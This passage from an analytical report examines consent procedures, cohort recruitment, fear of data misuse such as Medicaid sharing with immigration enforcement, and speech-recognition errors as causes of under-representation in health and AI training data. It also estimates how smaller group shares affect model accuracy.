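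The South Carolina programme left out patients who did nothing, whereas an opt-out would have included them. *Opt-In and Opt-Out Consent Procedures* (de Man, Wieland-Jorna and colleagues, 2023) reviews 15 studies in which researchers wanted to reuse people's routine health records. Thirteen used opt-in, one used opt-out and one compared the two. Consent averaged 84% in the opt-in studies and was 96.8% in the opt-out study.

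A trial in South Australia linked children's vaccination records to their hospital records and randomly assigned mothers to an opt-in or opt-out procedure. Under opt-in, 120 of 564 mothers agreed (21%), while under opt-out, 540 of 565 stayed in (95.6%).

Because the letters were assigned at random, the two groups should have held similar opinions. Under opt-in, 79% of mothers were absent, but under opt-out only 4.4% objected. By that measure, about one in eighteen of the mothers absent under opt-in would have actively objected. The true share of unwilling mothers was probably higher, because some who disliked the idea will have ignored the opt-out letter too.

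The 84% average for opt-in seems to contradict the trial's 21%, but it describes hardly any actual programme. Rates in the 13 opt-in studies ran from 18.6% to 99%, and the average is weighted by size. Three large studies supply 83% of all the people approached, and in each of them staff asked people directly: at the end of a telephone interview, at the hospital registration desk, or during a clinic visit. The middle study of the 13 had a consent rate of 66%. The method of asking appears to matter a good deal:

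- Requests by post had an average consent rate of 56.5%.
- Spoken requests had 85.5%.
- Forms that people filled in at registration or intake had 90.3%.

Reminders also seem to help, though by less than the review's text suggests. The text reports 75.5% for postal studies with reminders and 52.9% for those without, but the counts in the review's table work out to 61% for the studies with reminders. None of these comparisons is controlled, since the studies asked different people for different things.

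The review also looked at consent bias, which arises when people's consent decisions leave researchers with data that doesn't represent the whole population. Under opt-in, people who consented tended to be better educated and better off, though not in every study. In the Australian trial, mothers with a university education were over three times as likely to opt in as those who had left school by about 16, and mothers in the highest income bracket were twice as likely as those in the lowest. A British study of patients with anaemia found that those in deprived areas were more likely to withhold consent, while a Dutch study of people taking an epilepsy drug found no difference by income. Under opt-out, the Australian researchers found no significant differences by education or income. Only 25 of 565 people refused, so the test could easily have missed a difference, but so few refusals couldn't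 distort the sample very much.

On ethnicity the review has very little. Only two of the opt-in studies compared groups, and neither opt-out study did:

- In a breast cancer register in New Zealand, 14.4% of Pacific women were recorded as not consenting, against 9.9% of European women and 9.8% of Māori women.
- In Dutch secure residential care for young people, 48.4% of those who consented were white, against 33.6% of those who refused.

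The review therefore can't show whether changing the default closes an ethnic gap. The New Zealand figures have the same flaw as the Michigan ones, because the register didn't distinguish women who refused from women who were never offered a form. Cancer had already spread in 13% of the women without consent, compared with 3% of those with it, and doctors may not have raised the subject with some of the sickest. De Man and colleagues note that all the opt-in studies counted people who did not reply as not consenting.

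### Large cohorts in 2025 and 2026

Our Future Health, a British programme that aims to recruit five million adults, set out to include groups that earlier research missed. It writes to people living within about five miles of a new appointment centre, and any adult can also join without a letter. Recruiters began in more deprived areas. Even so, Straub, Benonisdottir and colleagues (2026) found in *Phenomic profiles and disease patterns of 1.9 million participants* that the programme under-represented every minority ethnic group but one. The most deprived fifth of the population made up 13% of participants, and the least deprived fifth made up 27%.

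Most of that shortfall arises before anyone consents. Cook, Adams and colleagues (2025), in *Cohort Profile*, estimate that 4.5% of the people or households who got a letter consented. Nobody knows which of the rest refused and which ignored the letter.

The programme's own figures show that more people drop out at the "stayed" stage, after they consent. By June 2025, 2.46 million people had consented, and 1.42 million had both answered the questionnaire and given a usable blood sample. Among people who had consented, 63% of those from the least deprived fifth had done both, compared with 48% of those from the most deprived fifth. Some will finish later, but the programme started early in poorer areas, so recent joiners are unlikely to explain the gap.

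Ethnic differences at this stage were small. Among people who completed the questionnaire, 77% of white, 75% of Asian and 73% of Black participants also gave a usable sample. The programme has no ethnicity data for people who consented but never started the questionnaire, so it can't identify which groups it lost at that point.

Black people make up 1.5% of full participants, compared with 3.3% of British adults. That is still 20,667 people, enough for developers to measure a model's errors on Black participants separately. Many hospital datasets are too small for this.

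All of Us, run by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), has done better with some excluded groups. In June 2026 the NIH (2026) announced that more than 883,000 people had enrolled and that data from more than 747,000 were open to researchers. It said 86% were from communities historically under-represented in research, but this category is broad. *Associations between loneliness severity and depression and suicidal ideation among older adults*, which used an earlier release of the data, explains that people qualify by meeting any one of several criteria, including being 65 or older, living in a rural area, or having a low income. The NIH announcement also lists women, and 63% of participants are female.

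Tang, Samarakoon and colleagues report in *2025Q4R6 v9 Data Characterization Report* that 52.4% of participants with whole genome data are white, 16.5% are Black and 3.4% are Asian. Black people make up about 13% of the American population and Asian people about 6%, so Black people are overrepresented among these participants, while Asian people are present at only about half their share of the population. Tang and colleagues still warn researchers against treating the cohort as representative of the country.

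Participants from excluded groups also seem to stay. Of the 31,798 who identify as American Indian or Alaska Native, 63% have a health record in the data, compared with about 65% of all participants, and 69% have genetic data, compared with at least 74% of all participants.

Explanations of how the programme managed this are informed guesses. Staff recruited at more than 340 sites, including community health centres, and worked with community organisations, according to *Additive and Multiplicative Effects of Socially Stigmatized Identities*. They also paid $25 to people they asked for measurements or samples. Spector-Bagdady, in *Even with New EMR Release from 'All of US'*, thinks the thorough consent process and community oversight probably contributed. Nobody has measured these effects separately, and there is no count of those who said no, because people volunteer through so many routes.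 The method is also expensive, and The Next Web's *NIH unveils the world's largest genomics-and-health database* (2026) reports a 72% cut to the programme's budget.

Geno4ME, a genome sequencing programme at the American hospital chain Providence, took a cheaper route and simply sent more invitations to the groups it expected to under-recruit. Dickey, Gronowski and colleagues, in *Participation in genetic screening*, drew 20,400 people from 750,320 eligible patients so that about 70% of those invited were not white. Of those invited, 7.5% enrolled:

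| Group | Enrolled |
|---|---|
| White | 12.2% |
| Asian | 6.5% |
| Black | 5.6% |
| Hispanic | 5.4% |
| Main language Spanish | 2.8% |
| Covered by Medicaid (public insurance for people on low incomes) | 8.7% |
| Living in a rural area | 10.6% |

Extra invitations changed who was in the dataset, though not how people responded, and 55% of those who enrolled were not white. At these rates, recruiters would need to invite about 2.2 Black patients for every white patient to enrol equal numbers. The Medicaid and rural figures are encouraging, since poorer and rural patients are usually missing. However, patients needed insurance, an email address, a phone number and a recent visit to a Providence doctor to be eligible, so the poorest and least connected were ineligible.

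Language was a harder problem. Providence offered everything in Spanish and still enrolled only 36 of the 1,304 people whose main language was Spanish. Adding a mailed brochure to the emails and texts made no significant difference overall. It appeared to help Asian patients, but that result was barely significant and was one of several subgroup comparisons, so it may be due to chance.

### How much of the absence is refusal

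Few of the people missing from these programmes have a documented refusal. In the South Carolina pilot, about 5% of the Black patients who did not enrol had declined an invitation. At Michigan, at most 4% of the Black patients missing from the biobank could have refused, because the rest were never eligible.

The loop, however, depends on why one group is missing more than another. Nearly all the white patients were missing from the Michigan biobank too. Of every 1,000 white patients, about 95 were eligible and 70 enrolled, while of every 1,000 Black patients, about 73 were eligible and 38 enrolled. These rates assume that patients with no recorded race are distributed across races like the rest. Black enrolment would have been 50 per 1,000 if Black patients had been eligible as often as white patients, and 54 if they had instead agreed to join as often once eligible.

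Refusal and recruitment rules therefore contribute about equally to the gap between Black and white patients at Michigan. Refusal may contribute slightly more, but its share is smaller if recruiters never asked some of the people counted as refusing. In South Carolina, refusal contributes only to the extent that people who did not respond meant to refuse.

For Asian patients at Michigan, by contrast, eligibility limited enrolment more than consent did. About 34 in every 1,000 were eligible and 18 in every 1,000 enrolled. Enrolment would have risen to 25 if they had consented at the same rate as white patients, and to 49 if they had instead been eligible at the same rate as white patients, with their own consent rate unchanged.

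## Testing whether bad treatment or bad accuracy causes withdrawal

At Michigan, refusal accounted for about half of the gap in enrolment between Black and white patients, but the number of refusals doesn't show why people refused. Staff may have treated patients badly, or a model may have made mistakes that patients noticed, and either explanation would fit the loop. But patients may instead have feared that someone would misuse their data, however good the service was.

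To choose the right remedy, a hospital needs to know why patients withdrew their data. If the harbour patients opted out because doctors dismissed them, a more accurate kidney model won't bring them back.

Of the three causes, only poor accuracy gets worse as a direct result of withdrawal, which can then lead more patients to withdraw. A model trained on fewer harbour records may make more mistakes on harbour patients, but the missing records don't make front-desk staff ruder or give anyone outside the hospital new access to the data. The Michigan account adds an indirect route by which treatment could also get worse, in which doctors treat patients worse because they rely on a biased tool.

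### Designs that would isolate each cause

To isolate one cause, a researcher needs it to vary while the other two stay the same. This is easiest with accuracy. A company can give a more accurate version of its product to randomly chosen users, leave the privacy terms alone, and count how many people in each group still use the product six months later.

Researchers can't randomly assign people to discrimination, but chance sometimes produces something similar. Patients who arrive at an emergency department usually see whichever doctor is free. If some doctors draw far more complaints than others, a researcher could compare how often their patients and other doctors' patients from the same week later opt out. Both groups are subject to the same data rules, and the hospital uses the same models on both.

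To isolate the effect of fear of data use, a researcher needs a rule change that applies in some places but not others while care stays the same. Courts and legislatures make such changes fairly often.

Most of the published evidence is much weaker than this, because it comes from surveys that ask people once about both their treatment and their data. If people who report discrimination also withhold more data, discrimination may be the cause, but other factors could explain both. A patient with a stigmatised illness may have more to hide and also be treated with more contempt, and a wary person may be more likely both to notice slights and to withhold information.

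### Discrimination and keeping things from the doctor

Nong, Williamson and colleagues (2022), in *Discrimination, trust, and withholding information from providers*, surveyed a nationally representative sample of American adults in May 2019 and analysed 2,029 complete responses. About 19% of respondents said they had experienced discrimination, hassle or belittling while seeking medical care, and 27.5% said they had at some point kept information from a healthcare provider because of concerns about privacy or security.

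People who reported discrimination had 3.7 times the odds of having withheld information (95% confidence interval 2.6 to 5.2), after adjusting for trust in providers, satisfaction with care, health, insurance, income, race and several other factors. Odds are the number of people who did something divided by the number who didn't, so this does not mean they were 3.7 times as likely to withhold. If the ratio held for the sample as a whole, about 51% of people who reported discrimination would have withheld information, compared with 22% of everyone else.

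Although that difference is large, four-fifths of the respondents reported no discrimination, and by the same arithmetic they make up nearly two thirds of the people who withheld. If discrimination caused the whole difference, ending it would cut withholding from 27.5% to about 22%.

The survey also measured trust. Respondents who doubted that providers would use their information responsibly had 2.3 times the odds of having withheld something. Discrimination might destroy trust and so lead people to withhold information, which would make trust a mediator, a step between the cause and the effect. Nong and colleagues did not test for mediation. They put trust and discrimination into the same model, so the figure of 3.7 for discrimination comes from comparing people who gave similar answers about trust. If trust is a mediator, the model has removed part of the effect of discrimination, and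 3.7 is too low. But 3.7 is too high if some people are more suspicious than the trust questions could capture. To find out which, researchers would have to survey the same people repeatedly and see what changed first.

A bigger problem is that the main question counts only information that people withheld "because you were concerned about privacy or security", which builds fear of data use into the outcome. A patient who lied about drinking because the last doctor had sneered might truthfully answer no. So the survey is evidence only that people who have experienced discrimination are more likely to have withheld information out of concern for privacy. Bad treatment may well cause that concern, by teaching people to expect that whatever they tell staff will be misused. The question also asks whether someone has *ever* withheld information, so they may have done so years before the discrimination.

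Nong and colleagues found the association for discrimination based on race, gender, education or income, weight, and age, with no significant difference between the types among people who reported any discrimination. A developer who checks for missing information only by race would therefore miss patients who stopped talking to their doctors after remarks about their weight.

### What people say they would share

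The link with discrimination is much less clear in surveys about willingness to share. *Community Comfort With Automatic Sharing of Race, Ethnicity, and Language Data*, by Brazer, Tessier-Sherman and colleagues, used a 2022 survey that asked 1,196 adults in Connecticut how likely they would be to let the places that treat them share their race, ethnicity and language automatically. Overall, 79% said very or somewhat likely. The odds of giving one of these answers were 0.46 times as high for Black respondents as for white respondents, or roughly 71% against 84%. Respondents who rarely or never trusted their provider to do what was best for them had a quarter of the odds of those who almost always did, though only 42 people were in the low-trust group.

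Past discrimination had no significant association with willingness, even before adjustment (odds ratio 0.67, interval 0.43 to 1.05). Only 170 people reported discrimination, so there may still be a real effect, but it is probably smaller than the one Nong and colleagues found for withholding. The two surveys asked about different things, and a patient may be willing to report their race but not a miscarriage.

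Developers also need data on race to calculate a model's error rate for each group. If a Black patient shares all her blood tests but not her race, her results still help train the model, but developers can't use them to check whether it works for Black patients.

In *Collecting Data on the Social Determinants of Health to Advance Health Equity*, Bender, Tong and colleagues (2025) emailed a questionnaire to 5,090 people at a Toronto cancer centre. Of the 549 who completed it, 31% felt they had been treated badly or unfairly in health care because of who they were, and people from visible minorities were much more likely than white people to say so. Yet they were no more uncomfortable than white people with the hospital collecting information on race, sexual orientation, housing, employment or social support. This seems to count against discrimination as a cause of withdrawal.

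Nonresponse weakens that conclusion. About nine in ten of those invited did not complete the questionnaire, and 45% of those who did skipped the question about whether it was important for the hospital to collect personal information. People who rented or lived in care homes skipped it more often than homeowners. Some of them were probably tired of the form, but some people who withhold information will also not answer a survey about it.

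A survey of 610 American adults in March 2023 comes closer to isolating fear of use, because participants considered sharing the same data with different recipients. Of the participants, 77% would share mental health data with doctors and nurses, 40% with health technology companies and 28% with private foundations. Each person's history with doctors is the same for every recipient, so differences in how doctors treated them can't explain the steep drop. Nearly two thirds of participants said they would trust researchers more if they could choose who received their data.

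The recipient does not fully explain people's willingness to share, though. Only 59% of the 78 Black participants would share mental health data even with doctors and nurses. For scans and other images, 73% of Black participants would share with doctors and nurses, compared with 88% of the whole sample. With health policy institutions, the figures were 33% for Black participants and 58% for white participants. The gap existed even with doctors and nurses, and it seems to have been wider with health policy institutions.

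All of these are answers to hypothetical questions, and direct evidence shows that such answers are a poor guide to behaviour. *Sharing Patient-Generated Health Data* (Fairfax, 2025) used a 2022 national survey that asked Americans whether they would be willing to share readings from personal health devices with providers and whether they had done so. Different factors were associated with willingness and with actual sharing. Perceived racial discrimination was significantly associated with willingness only among Black men and white men, while poor quality of care was significantly associated with actual sharing among Black and Hispanic women. The differences between groups may be partly noise, because dividing the survey by both race and gender leaves fairly few people in each. The mismatch between willingness and behaviour is harder to dismiss, and it fits the English polls in which far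 more people said they would opt out than ever did.

Illness is another complication. In Connecticut, people with a chronic disease such as diabetes or asthma had 1.58 times the odds of being willing to share, after adjustment. People who regularly move between clinics have a use for shared records, which could outweigh a bad experience at one clinic. But people who rated their own health as fair or poor were less willing, with 0.54 times the odds of those in very good or excellent health, and Brazer and colleagues could only speculate about why.

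### Medicaid records and immigration enforcement

For many years, government websites assured people applying for Medicaid that officials would use their details only to run the programme. In a 2013 policy, Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) also said it would not use health data for enforcement. ICE withdrew that policy in October 2025, according to NPR's *Medicaid can share data with ICE*, a few months after the press first reported the change.

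The legal position has since moved back and forth:

- On 25 November 2025 the federal agency that oversees Medicaid published a notice of the sharing without inviting public comment, according to KFF's *CMS Plans to Share Data with ICE Could Exacerbate Immigrant Families’ Fears*. A court order was then blocking it in some states.
- On 6 January 2026 the agency was free to resume while a lawsuit by 22 states continued, according to the Economic Policy Institute's *HHS shares personal information on Medicaid recipients with immigration enforcement agency*. A judge had limited the range of data that it could send.
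- In July 2026 Joffe-Block (2026), in *ICE shared Medicaid data it wasn't supposed to have with Palantir*, reported court filings which showed that Medicaid officials had improperly given ICE data on millions of people. ICE had passed the data to Palantir, the company at the centre of this year's rise in English opt-outs.

Patients who had doubted the official assurances turned out to be right.

KFF's *Potential Implications of the New Medicaid Data Sharing Agreement* explains that ICE gets its Medicaid data from a national system of records that researchers also use. An immigrant who leaves Medicaid to avoid ICE therefore also stops adding to a research database. Researchers generally get the records almost two years late, so they will not see 2025 departures until about 2027.

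The best measurement of such departures comes from California, where Medi-Cal, the state's Medicaid programme, had opened full coverage to undocumented adults. *Medi-Cal Enrollment Declines Amid Heightened Immigration Enforcement in California* (Ong, Luebeck and colleagues, 2026) tracks the adults who gained coverage this way, most of them undocumented. Their enrolment rose to nearly 1.45 million by mid-2025. Immigration arrests in the state then more than tripled, and by December enrolment had fallen by about 70,000. The paper divides the fall into three parts.

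| Part of the fall | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| What would have happened if the group had followed the rest of Medi-Cal | 33,400 | 48% |
| Arrests of people who may have been eligible | 13,700 | 20% |
| Unexplained, and consistent with fear | 22,900 | 33% |

The unexplained part is about 1.6% of the people enrolled in June. This estimate may be too low, because not everyone who was arrested had been enrolled. It may also be too high, because the governor's May 2025 proposal to freeze coverage for undocumented adults from 2026 could have discouraged enrollment, and rising wages may have made some people ineligible.

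The comparison with the rest of Medi-Cal is uncertain. In the first half of the year, enrolment in the mostly undocumented group grew by 1.9% while enrolment among other adults shrank by 1.3%, so enrolment trends already differed before the arrests rose. Ong and colleagues describe their findings as consistent with fear but do not claim to have shown its effect.

Even if fear drove these people away, they may have been afraid of several things. *Moral Injury Among Physicians Caring for Immigrant Patients Amid Anti-Immigrant Policies* lists changes that came almost together in 2025, including the data sharing, the end of a policy that had protected hospitals from immigration agents, and arrests in or near hospitals. Someone who fears arrest at a clinic has a reason to stay away from it, but little reason to cancel insurance. People who left the insurance programme were more likely afraid of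 being on record, or of any dealings with government.

An earlier case more clearly separates avoiding care from avoiding records. In 2018 the US government announced plans to widen the "public charge" rule, under which officials can refuse permanent residence to immigrants they expect to depend on public benefits. *Self-Pay Emergency Department Visits by Undocumented Patients After 2018 Public Charge Announcement* compares patients who were probably undocumented with US-born patients at Los Angeles hospitals that serve poorer people. After the announcement, the first group made about as many emergency visits per patient as before, but paid for about 1,755 visits themselves that public insurance might have fully covered. Self-payment also rose among US-born patients, but the increase was smaller and began later.

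The average listed charge for an uncomplicated visit was $5,670. Few of these patients can have paid that much, but they took on a bill they could probably have avoided, which is much stronger evidence than a survey answer. They kept going to hospital, so they can't have been avoiding how hospitals treated them. Hospitals still had records of the visits, but the insurance data lost them, so a model trained on hospital records would have been much less affected than one trained on insurance claims.

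Hospitals generally don't record immigration status, so it has to be inferred from other data. *Trends in Emergency Department Visits Among Undocumented Patients* (Salhi, Rapaport and colleagues, 2026) identifies undocumented patients in Massachusetts partly by a type of emergency insurance available to them, along with preferred language. If frightened patients stop using the insurance, as they did in Los Angeles, a count based on insurance alone would fall even if just as many undocumented patients visited.

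The American court cases could still provide the test of fear that a clean design requires. According to CHLPI's *Medicaid Data Sharing with ICE* (2026), a legal summary from a Harvard law centre, data sharing still differs by state, so a researcher could compare enrolment between states where the data are shared and states where they aren't. But many patients will not know which rules apply in their state, and news of the sharing reaches people in every state. New federal rules also removed Medicaid eligibility from some legal immigrants, including refugees, from 1 October 2026, as *US Poised To Boot Legal Immigrants From Medicaid* (Galewitz, Jones and Boyd-Barrett, 2026) reported the day before. Enrolment after that date will therefore fall for reasons unrelated to fear.

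### What users do when speech recognition fails

Speech recognition is the best place to look for the effect of accuracy alone, because no doctor or government agency is involved. The software has also been much less accurate for some groups than for others. Scientific American's *Speech Recognition Tech Is Yet Another Example of Bias* describes a study in which programs from five leading companies made about twice as many errors for Black speakers as for white ones. The article's author, Claudia, had stopped using Apple's Siri, partly because it recognised her name only when she said it the American way.

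The technology has improved a good deal since that 2020 study. In *Deaf and Hard of Hearing Access to Intelligent Personal Assistants* (2026), half of the 20 deaf and hard-of-hearing participants had no recognition errors when they spoke naturally to Amazon's Alexa. The researchers had not been sure that any of them would succeed.

*Can Voice Assistants Be Microaggressors?* (2023) describes a randomised experiment that isolates the effect of accuracy. The researchers assigned 108 Black and white participants to a voice assistant programmed to make either many errors or few. They measured psychological responses, so the experiment can show how errors make people feel, but not whether people would stop using the assistant or refuse to supply recordings.

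*This Wasn't Made for Me* (2026) is the most useful recent source on behaviour. Between 2023 and 2025, Liang and Wassink questioned 215 speakers of under-represented American dialects, all regular users of voice technology. Participants in Atlanta were mostly Black, those on the Gulf Coast Black or French Creole, those in Miami Beach largely Caribbean and Latino, and those in Tucson mostly Native American.

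When the software misunderstood them, 83% of participants repeated themselves. At the three sites where the survey listed slowing down as an answer, 71% chose it. Half of all participants also ticked "I just stop using it". The researchers then asked whether people would give voice samples to improve the software.

| Site | Participants | "I just stop using it" | Would give voice samples |
|---|---|---|---|
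| Gulf Coast | 61 | 36% | 85% |
| Atlanta | 86 | 48% | 62% |
| Miami Beach | 43 | 56% | 88% |
| Tucson | 25 | 80% | 76% |
| All | 215 | 50% | 76% |

Liang and Wassink read the third column as complete abandonment, but it can hardly mean that for most people, since everyone in the sample still used voice technology regularly. The question asked how people dealt with a problem, so many who ticked the box may have meant that they gave up on one task or one device. The sample also excludes anyone who had abandoned voice technology altogether, which would make leaving look rarer than it is. Many people with standard accents have also given up on automated phone lines, so without a comparison group of standard-English speakers, nobody can say how much of this is due to dialect.

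The result in the last column fits the claimed loop least well. These people had put up with the errors, and many thought that the software ignored their culture, yet only 7% refused to give recordings. Sites where more people gave up on the software did not consistently have fewer people offering recordings. The offers were to university researchers who wanted to fix the problem, and people might be less willing to help a technology company. Some participants also wanted payment. Still, people seem able to be frustrated with a product and quite willing to give the data it lacks.

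Adapting one's speech can also damage the data. One Gulf Coast participant told the researchers, "I put on my white voice when I use it." The company still collects recordings from such a user, but they contain less of the dialect that the model needs to learn. This could hurt the next model in much the same way as if the user had left, and it would be harder to spot because the group would look as large as ever in the company's figures.

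Few of these users seem likely to complain. Many blamed themselves, even when they knew the software was at fault. One Tucson participant usually thought, "what am I doing wrong". Gulf Coast participants blamed themselves the most and were also the most inclined to accept the technology and carry on. *Should AI Mimic People?* (2025) describes similar extra effort among Black users of AI writing tools, including one whose changes to a phone's autocorrect settings didn't work as expected.

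There is some evidence that people leave. In *StepWrite* (2025), several non-native English speakers gave up on Microsoft Word's voice commands after repeated misfires, but this was during a study session, and they may have used them again later. Liang and Wassink cite an earlier survey in which about 76% of people who found the effort and worries of voice assistants excessive said they would never return. "Worries" may include privacy, so the figure doesn't isolate the effect of accuracy. The autocomplete experiment comes closest to doing so, but it recorded only what the workers said they would do.

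How people react probably depends on what else they can do. Someone who finds dictation annoying can type, but someone who can't use their hands, or whose bank answers the phone with a speech recogniser, will keep trying until it works. Such dependent users would go on supplying data however badly they were treated, which would weaken the loop but leave the unfairness in place.

### The best supported cause

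Fear of how data will be used is the best-supported cause of withdrawal. In Los Angeles, people changed a costly behaviour after an announcement, and a comparison group changed less and later. In England, opt-outs nearly doubled in the month after the government announced a new data collection, while care stayed much the same. The Californian figures are consistent with fear as a cause, but they could have other explanations. People in the American cases feared losing their right to stay in the country, so those cases are weak evidence of how an excluded group would respond to a milder worry, such as a company profiting from health records.

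Discrimination has the largest association with withdrawal in surveys, but no study design shows which came first. It is probably a cause, and the question Nong and colleagues asked suggests that it works partly by making people fear misuse of their data. If so, a hospital that changed only its data rules would leave a cause of that fear in place. A cheap next step would be to link complaints about staff to later opt-outs, since hospitals already hold the complaints.

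Of the three possible causes of withdrawal, poor accuracy has the least evidence, although a self-reinforcing loop depends on it most directly. There is good evidence that errors annoy people and make them change how they speak, but little that errors make people leave, and hardly any that errors make them refuse to share data. Companies that run voice assistants could settle much of this from their own logs, by releasing an improved speech recogniser to a random half of users and comparing how many speakers of each dialect in each half still used the assistant a year later.

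## Estimating what the missing data do to a model

Developers can estimate how much the missing data harm a model in two steps, whatever people's reasons for withdrawing. They first calculate how far the group's share of the data has fallen, which is exact arithmetic. They then estimate how much accuracy the model loses from a drop of that size. This loss depends heavily on the task, and in several recent experiments it was close to zero.

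### From withdrawal rates to shares

Suppose a group makes up a share *s* of the population, a fraction *k* of its members end up in the data, and a fraction *m* of everyone else does. The group's share of the data is then

*s·k* / (*s·k* + (1 − *s*)·*m*)

*k* and *m* affect the result only through their ratio. The table applies the formula to the rates for Black and white patients in English hospital records and in the South Carolina screening pilot. The starting shares of 4% and 25% are round numbers chosen for illustration.

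| | English opt-outs | South Carolina enrolment |
|---|---|---|
| Group's share of the population | 4% | 25% |
| Fraction of the group in the data | 95.39% | 3.46% |
| Fraction of everyone else in the data | 97.13% | 10.5% |
| Group's share of the data | 3.93% | 9.9% |

English opt-outs barely move the group's share, whereas opt-in enrolment cuts it by three-fifths.

### From shares to errors

A learning curve plots a model's error against the number of training records. *Sample Size Calculations for Developing Clinical Prediction Models* (2026) describes a common way to estimate one, which is to train on small samples, fit an inverse power law to the results, and extend the curve to larger samples. For a single group with *n* records, the law looks like this:

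error = *a* + *b* / *nᶜ*

Here *a* is the error that no amount of data would remove, because patients with identical records can have different outcomes. The rest is avoidable error, which shrinks as the number of records grows. A convenient assumption is that *c* is one half, which makes avoidable error inversely proportional to the square root of the number of records, so halving that error takes four times the data.

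On that assumption, if a group keeps a fraction *r* of its records, its avoidable error grows by a factor of 1/√*r*. Losing 4.61% of records raises avoidable error by about 2.4%. A group that enrols at 3.46% when everyone else enrols at 10.5% has about a third of the records it would have had at the higher rate, which raises its avoidable error by about 74%.

Suppose a model makes mistakes on 15% of patients in the group, and 10 percentage points of that error are unavoidable. The English loss would raise the error rate to 15.1%, or 12 more mistakes among 10,000 patients. The South Carolina shortfall would raise it to 18.7%, or about 370 more.

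These figures are illustrations, since nobody has measured the curve for either dataset. If *c* were a quarter, the two increases would be 1.2% and 32%, and if it were one, they would be 4.8% and 203%. The English figure is small in every case. Even if the opt-out rate among Black patients has doubled since that analysis, the square-root rule gives an increase of only about 5%. Extending a curve beyond the sample sizes researchers have tried is also risky, and *Sample Size Calculations* reports that the accuracy of such extensions varies.

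The curve is least trustworthy for very small groups, where a few patients can change the model. *A decomposition of Fisher’s information to inform sample size* gives the example of a model for acute kidney injury. A standard formula recommends at least 511 patients, but a random sample of that size from the available records would include about 40 Black and 13 Asian patients, too few for the model to be reliable for either group before anyone withdrew. The full dataset has 1,584 Black and 508 Asian patients, so a developer using all of it could lose many records from either group and still have more than the 511-patient sample would.

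The rule's biggest weakness is that it counts only a group's own records as helping that group. If the model learns the same thing from other patients' records, which researchers call transfer, the missing records do less harm than the rule estimates, and may do none.

### Experiments that change a group's share

*When does Subgroup Balance Matter?* (Alloula, Jones and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training models on a random part of a dataset, then continuing the training on eleven further sets of equal size, in which one group's share ran from 0% to 100% in steps of ten points. The tests covered many groupings of chest X-rays, skin images and online comments. The chest X-ray model did equally well on older patients whether or not the further training included any, but a skin model was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source when the further training left that source out.

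The best predictor of which groups would benefit from a larger share of the data was how differently the model represented the groups internally. Neither rarity in the original data nor poor initial accuracy predicted this. A neural network converts each image into a list of numbers before it makes a decision. If healthy lungs from two groups produce similar lists, and so do diseased lungs, examples from one group also help the model classify images from the other.

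In a toy version of the experiment, a model had to sort pictures of red and green digits into odd and even. Colour is irrelevant to that task, so a model trained on one colour also worked on the other. Training on digits under five did not prepare the model for larger ones.

Alloula and colleagues also proved a limit for models in which only the final layer is retrained. The limit depends on ε, which measures how far apart the model's internal representations of the two groups are among patients with the same diagnosis, from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). Changing the mix of groups can change one group's accuracy by at most 2ε plus the change in overall accuracy. If ε is 0.01, changing the mix can lower a group's accuracy by at most two percentage points more than overall accuracy falls. A larger ε makes a bigger loss possible but not certain.

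In the data studied, technical differences such as the angle of the X-ray usually separated patients more than demographic differences did. For two large radiology models, balancing the training data by race or gender had little effect, while balancing it by type of image raised accuracy by two or three points.

This is good evidence that a group's share of the training data can shrink without the model getting worse for that group, but the experiment was an easier test than real withdrawal would be. The total amount of data stayed fixed, so other patients' records replaced the missing ones, and the starting models had already been trained on some of each group. Models trained from scratch were up to ten times as sensitive to the mix of patients. The groupings were also coarse, so comparing white with non-white patients could miss worse performance for one community, such as the harbour patients.

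Studies of skin cancer detection disagree about whether the mix of male and female patients in the training data affects the gap in performance between the sexes. Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness and sex differences in skin cancer detection*, trained models on photographs from Brazil, varying the share of female patients from 0% to 100%. The neural network was more accurate for men overall (69%) than for women (65%), but the mix made no significant difference, so adding women's records would probably not have closed the gap. Raumanns, Schouten and colleagues (2026), in *Effect of Demographic Bias on Skin Lesion Classification*, used a much larger archive of images taken through a dermatoscope and found that gaps between the sexes mainly followed the training mix.

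Age did not follow the same pattern as sex in the larger archive. The models did best on younger patients even when the training data favoured older ones. Comparing a group's share of the data with its error is therefore not enough to show that missing data caused the error. In *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a chest X-ray model did worst on the youngest and oldest patients, who were also underrepresented. Missing data could explain this, but the archive experiments suggest that the reason could equally be a difference in how hard the images are to read.

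The most direct experiment on race is small. In *An investigation of race bias in deep learning-based segmentation of prostate MRI*, Alqarni, Jones and colleagues (2025) trained models to outline the prostate on scans from a London hospital trust. Each model learned from 24 patients, and the share who were Black ranged from 0% to 100% in steps of 25 points. Outlines were scored from 0 to 1 by their overlap with an expert's. The gap in scores between white and Black patients narrowed by about 0.006 for every 25-point rise in the Black share, and was significant only for the model trained entirely on white patients. The effect was slight even though extra data should help most when a model has so few patients to learn from.

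Better models may need the group's data less. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) uses a small sample to estimate whether a chest X-ray model would gain more from extra Black patients or from a broader mix. It scores models by AUC, the chance that the model ranks a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it. With an older type of network, choosing the data this way raised the AUC for partial lung collapse in Black patients from 0.64 to 0.69, against 0.70 for white patients. With a stronger network, the AUC for the same condition started at about 0.85 and fell slightly. The AUC for pneumonia in Black patients rose from 0.771 to 0.784, but the AUCs for most other conditions hardly changed.

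These results suggest that a modest loss of records would probably reduce a model's performance by somewhere between nothing and the square-root estimate. The drop could be larger where the group needs something that can't be learned from the majority's records, as it is for the harbour patients. A developer could get a fair estimate of the effect of having fewer records by removing some of the group's records at random and retraining, but this wouldn't measure the effect of losing particular people.

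### Errors that more records would not fix

A model can make more mistakes on a group without having learned less about it. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues, 2026) compared 117 chest X-ray models at two hospitals that recorded race. Within each hospital, no model's AUC differed significantly between racial groups, so the models ranked patients about equally well in every group.

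A hospital also has to choose a threshold, the score above which the model flags an X-ray, and at that threshold the groups' false alarm rates did differ. At one hospital, the difference was significant for 107 of the models, with a median gap of 12 false alarms per 100 X-rays without the condition. At the other, it was significant for 54 models, with a median gap of 6. Scores tended to be higher for one group than for another, so a shared threshold produced different false alarm rates. Pretraining the image-processing part of the model on race-balanced images did not remove the gap.

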